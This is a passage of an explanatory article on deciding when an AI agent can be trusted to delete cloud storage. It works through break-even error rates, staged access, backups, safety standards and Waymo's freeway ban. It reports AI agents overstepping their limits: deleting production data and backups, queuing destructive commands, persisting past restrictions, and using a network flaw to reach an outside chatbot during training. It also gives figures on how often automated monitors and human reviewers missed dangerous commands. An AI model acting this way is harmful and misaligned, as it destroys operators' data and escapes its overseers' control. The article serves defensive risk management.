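Restoring the same snapshot 300 times in one afternoon would be weak evidence that a restore will work months later, because the problem that breaks it, such as a lost encryption key, may not have occurred yet. A nightly restore job like the one Grigorev set up after losing his database would take ten months to reach 300 restores, but it would test the backup under changing conditions.

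The calculation also fails if the agent can destroy the backup, as the agent at DataTalks.Club did with the automatic snapshots. The team can check by trying to delete a disposable volume's backup with the agent's own credentials, which should not work.

For actions that no backup can undo, such as sending an email, the team has to use the full loss in the calculation.

### When one loss could end the company

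Break-even is too lenient a standard for a company that couldn't survive a large loss. At 200 deletions a night, an agent that gets one in 40,000 wrong would save $365,000 a year and, on average, lose the same amount. It would have an 84% chance of causing at least one $200,000 loss within the year. A company with $150,000 in the bank might have to close after that loss, before later savings could make up for it.

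Such a company should directly limit the chance of an unrecoverable loss. If it accepts a 1% chance per year, the agent may cause at most one such loss in about 7.3 million deletions. Showing this through trials alone would take about 22 million error-free deletions, or about 300 years of nightly runs. Even with a backup that restores 99% of wrong deletions, it would take about 218,000 error-free deletions, or three years of nightly runs.

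Testing can't solve this problem, so the team has to put the most important volumes beyond the agent's reach. Cloud providers offer deletion protection, a lock that someone has to remove before anyone can delete the resource. If the agent's credential can't remove the lock, the team can lock the customer database and use the break-even calculation for everything else. A limit on deletions per night also helps, because an agent that misreads a project's status may otherwise delete twenty volumes at once.

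### Five stages of access

The team can widen the agent's permissions in stages and require more evidence as the possible loss grows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar approach to a new model. The company allowed limited, monitored use, paused access when problems appeared, turned those problems into new tests, and then restored access.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence to collect first |
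|---|---|---|
| Read only | List the volumes it would delete | Every key on its machine fails to delete a disposable volume |
| Writes to a copy | Delete volumes in a separate copy of the account | Owners have checked its lists; it can't reach the live account from the copy |
| Reversible live writes | Take a live volume out of use but keep it intact | About 60 clean trials on the copy; the team has put volumes back successfully |
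| Deletion with separate approval | Delete the volumes on a list that a person has approved | About 300 successful restores; backups beyond its reach; reviewers catch planted mistakes |
| Unattended deletion | Delete volumes without asking | About 1,500 clean trials of live deletion; locks on the most important volumes; a nightly limit |

The numbers of trials and restores are for the example company, and another team would have to calculate its own.

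The trials have to cover the operation the agent will perform. An agent that lists the right volumes may still send the wrong identifier to the deletion tool, so the team needs to run the trials on a copy of the system where deletions really happen. The team should report every attempt, including runs that crashed or somebody stopped.

The trials should also include reworded requests and broken tools, as Rabanser and colleagues' tests did. For the storage agent, a useful test would be a tool that times out and returns an empty list of attached volumes, since the agent might then conclude that every volume is unused. Grigorev's loss began similarly, when Terraform couldn't find its record and behaved as if nothing existed.

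At the stage of reversible live writes, the agent might detach a volume, label it and leave it for 30 days. If a mistake costs $100 in interrupted work, the break-even error rate is about 1 in 20, so 60 clean trials are enough. After the 30 days, a simple program can snapshot and delete any volume that nobody has asked for. The agent never needs destructive access, and the company still gets nearly all the savings, so many teams should probably stop at this stage. But 30 days is too short for the annual audit's volume, so the team would have to keep the snapshots for more than a year.

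If the team goes further, a person who isn't busy with the agent's task should approve the complete list of volumes at once. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests state whether an action is reversible and let a person reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. The team can test its reviewers by adding a few live volumes to the list and counting how many the reviewers catch.

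The storage team should log every harmful command the agent attempts, even if it fails or is blocked. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. The team should record an event like that as a success for the safeguard and a failure for the agent.

The team should also decide in advance when to withdraw access. At the break-even rate of 1 in 499, an agent would make about 12 wrong deletions in 30 nights, so the team could move the agent back to the approval stage if it makes more than 12 recoverable mistakes in a month. The team should remove its destructive access the same day if it causes a single unrecoverable loss or tries even once to delete a backup.

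Some of these requirements come from published guidance or research, and others from the arithmetic and the accidents described earlier.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and have a person approve the serious ones | The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners |
| Test with reworded requests and tool faults; treat severe violations as a separate hard limit | Rabanser and colleagues |
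| Show whether an action is reversible; don't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference | Salerno and colleagues |
| Start with limited, monitored use, and turn failures into new tests | OpenAI |
| Review high-stakes changes to live systems personally | Anthropic |
| Numbers of trials and restores; the five stages; near misses counted as failures; thresholds for withdrawal | Inferred from the break-even calculation and known accidents |

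### Targets in safety engineering

Engineers who design protective systems also start from the harm a failure would do. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as the controls that shut a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, with separate scales for functions that act at most once a year and those that act more often.

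| Level | Chance of failing when needed (at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

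For rarely used functions, the level 4 limit is a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues give it as below 1 in 100,000, which is the strict end of the level 4 range.

The storage agent's rating depends heavily on the choice of scale. One wrong deletion in 40,000 looks like level 4 if the team reads it as the chance of failing when needed. But the agent deletes 200 volumes a night, so it makes a wrong deletion about every 4,800 hours. On the scale for frequent use, that is about twenty times the maximum rate even for level 1.

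A company wouldn't normally apply this standard to disk storage, since it is meant for dangers to people and the environment. It is still a useful comparison because its levels apply to the protective function, not to the process that might go wrong. For a pressure tank, an engineer only has to prove that the valve will shut when the pressure rises. The storage account's equivalents of the valve are the backup and the deletion lock, which are much easier to test than the agent's judgment.

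Rabanser and colleagues cite a stricter target from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm that rate by flying, so manufacturers rely on analysis, redundant parts and controlled development as well as tests. American and European rules for large aircraft also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The storage team could adopt the same rule without calculating any probabilities. It would rule out any design in which one mistaken command from the agent could destroy both the customer database and its backup.

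IEC 61508 also allows engineers to count past use as evidence, under the name "proven in use", but only under strict conditions. The component must have a clearly limited function. Its previous conditions of use must be the same as or close to the new ones, and engineers must analyse the effect of any differences. They can count only periods in which people would have detected and reported any failures. A month of clean logs from the storage agent would probably not meet this last condition, because the agent may have deleted volumes that nobody has looked for yet.

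### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Driverless taxis have a far longer record than any storage agent. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. That is 841 fewer injury crashes, or roughly 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

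The figures are Waymo's own, but outside evidence is consistent with them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, finding that they posed an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market.

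The department's decision doesn't contradict the crash record. Waymo has described its human benchmarks as crash rates for surface streets. It began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025, so construction closures on freeways can have made up only a small part of the 270 million miles. The record also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cars that drive into a closure without hitting anything. According to the company, the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

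Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It began bringing back freeway rides in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

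We don't yet know whether Waymo's cars handle closures worse than people do. To find out, we would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly and how often human drivers enter them. But the department only had to decide whether the company had shown that its cars were safe in those conditions. The department also limited the ban to freeways, and Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

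The storage agent's record could have the same gap. A hundred thousand clean deletions of old test disks would be strong evidence about how the agent handles those disks, but not about how it would handle a standby copy of the customer database. If the team found that the agent had tried to delete such a copy, it could withdraw access to databases and let the agent keep deleting test disks.

### When the count starts again

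In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises another problem with long records. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles in its record came from a system different from the one now on the road. An agent's record has the same problem whenever the agent's model, prompt or tools change.

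| Change | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|
| New model | Deletion trials start again; restore tests still count |
| New prompt, or an instruction added after a mistake | Deletion trials start again |
| New tool or credential | Deletion trials start again, and the team repeats its check of what the agent can reach |
| New kind of volume | The record still covers the old kinds; trials of the new kind start from zero |
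| More deletions per night | The record still counts, but the yearly risk rises |
| New backup system | Restore tests start again; deletion trials still count |

A new model may be better on average and still fail in a new way. OpenAI reported in July that its model for long tasks had shown unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

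The team doesn't need to start from zero after every corrected typo. An old record is some evidence about a slightly changed agent, and the team can treat it as a prior if it has good reasons to think the change doesn't matter. But it should be careful with small changes of wording, because some agents did worse when requests were rephrased.

Frequent changes limit how much a team can learn from live use. If the model changes every 90 nights, the agent makes 18,000 deletions before the count starts again. Even if all of them are correct, the team can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 6,000. If each deletion saves $5, that evidence justifies unattended deletion only when the average loss from a wrong deletion is below $30,000. Without a backup, the team would need 120,000 trials, far more than it can collect before the model changes.

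Replaying old decisions can shorten the wait. The team can give the new model the information the old one had on past nights, ask it which volumes it would delete, and check its answers against what later turned out to be in use. The team could run thousands of these trials in a day without deleting anything. OpenAI checked its new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which its model had misbehaved. It warned that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, because models act partly at random and the reconstructed setting is imperfect.

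### What companies and governments ask for

OpenAI has started to require written evidence before giving its own models more access. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of training. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can appear as models improve.

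Waymo already uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and describes its crash data as a retrospective check. The freeway incidents are a reminder that a safety case can be wrong or incomplete.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think it can yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, and OpenAI treats this step as a large change in risk. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company may stop training or withhold a release if the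 evidence falls short.

The same report describes how long it took to stop an agent in September that had used a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot during training. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the job for another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the production volume in nine seconds. A stop button can limit a long series of deletions, but it can't replace a lock or a backup.

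Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, but its own experiment suggests that a hurried review would add little. Automatic review missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six of those 116, so using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the automatic reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so people and the automatic reviewer seem to have found some of the same commands hard to judge. Anthropic's advice makes sense only if users review more carefully than the testers did, which is a good reason to save personal review for a few important changes.

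Government guidance is more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This rule is simple to apply and would have prevented most of the losses described earlier. But it also rules out unattended deletion when the team has a tested backup and little to lose, which seems too strict.

### Cost, human error and delay

Only the largest tests take too much work to be practical. If a person needs two minutes to check each deletion, 120,000 trials take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, while 1,500 take 50 hours. Backups also add to the number of trials needed. If keeping a snapshot costs $1, each deletion saves only $4, and the number rises from 1,500 to about 1,900.

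The team can reduce the work further by concentrating on difficult volumes. Suppose one live volume in a hundred looks unused, and the agent makes mistakes only on those. A random set of 1,500 trials would contain about 15 of them, so 15 trials on difficult volumes alone would be just as informative. This works only if the agent does handle the easy volumes perfectly and the team thinks of every kind of difficult volume, including the standby database.

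Companies pay for safeguards when they think the risk justifies the expense. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A small company with little storage may sensibly decide that neither the agent nor the testing is worth the trouble, and use AWS's automatic rule instead.

An agent should be compared with real engineers, who also delete the wrong things. Human approval of an agent's actions doesn't guarantee safety. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged. When users approved actions manually, 6.3% of these sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. With automatic review, 2.4% did. Users chose the mode, so the difference may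 partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

The break-even calculation applies to people too. An engineer who gets one deletion in 1,000 wrong, in an account where each mistake costs $200,000, loses an average of $200 per deletion to save $5. That engineer shouldn't delete volumes without a backup either. If the company already has a good backup and the agent makes fewer mistakes than the engineer, requiring the engineer to do the work makes losses more likely. The agent needs separate evidence mainly because it works faster and may repeat the same mistake across hundreds of volumes before anyone notices.

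Waiting also costs money. If the team gets no savings during a trial of 120,000 deletions, it forgoes $600,000, three times the loss it wants to avoid. The ratio doesn't depend on these figures, because the trial needs about 3L/b deletions and each would have saved b. So it makes little sense to wait for proof of reliability when a company could survive the loss and could buy a backup instead. With the backup, the forgone savings fall to about $7,500, and the team can collect most of that by using the stage of reversible live writes.

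Acting quickly is sometimes valuable enough to justify destructive access on much less evidence. Suppose an agent shuts down servers that intruders have taken over. If each correct shutdown prevents $50,000 of damage and each mistaken one costs $200,000, the agent breaks even when 20% of its shutdowns are mistaken. Fourteen trials without a mistake would be enough to show that the failure rate is below 20%, which would justify granting access if the company could survive the mistakes.
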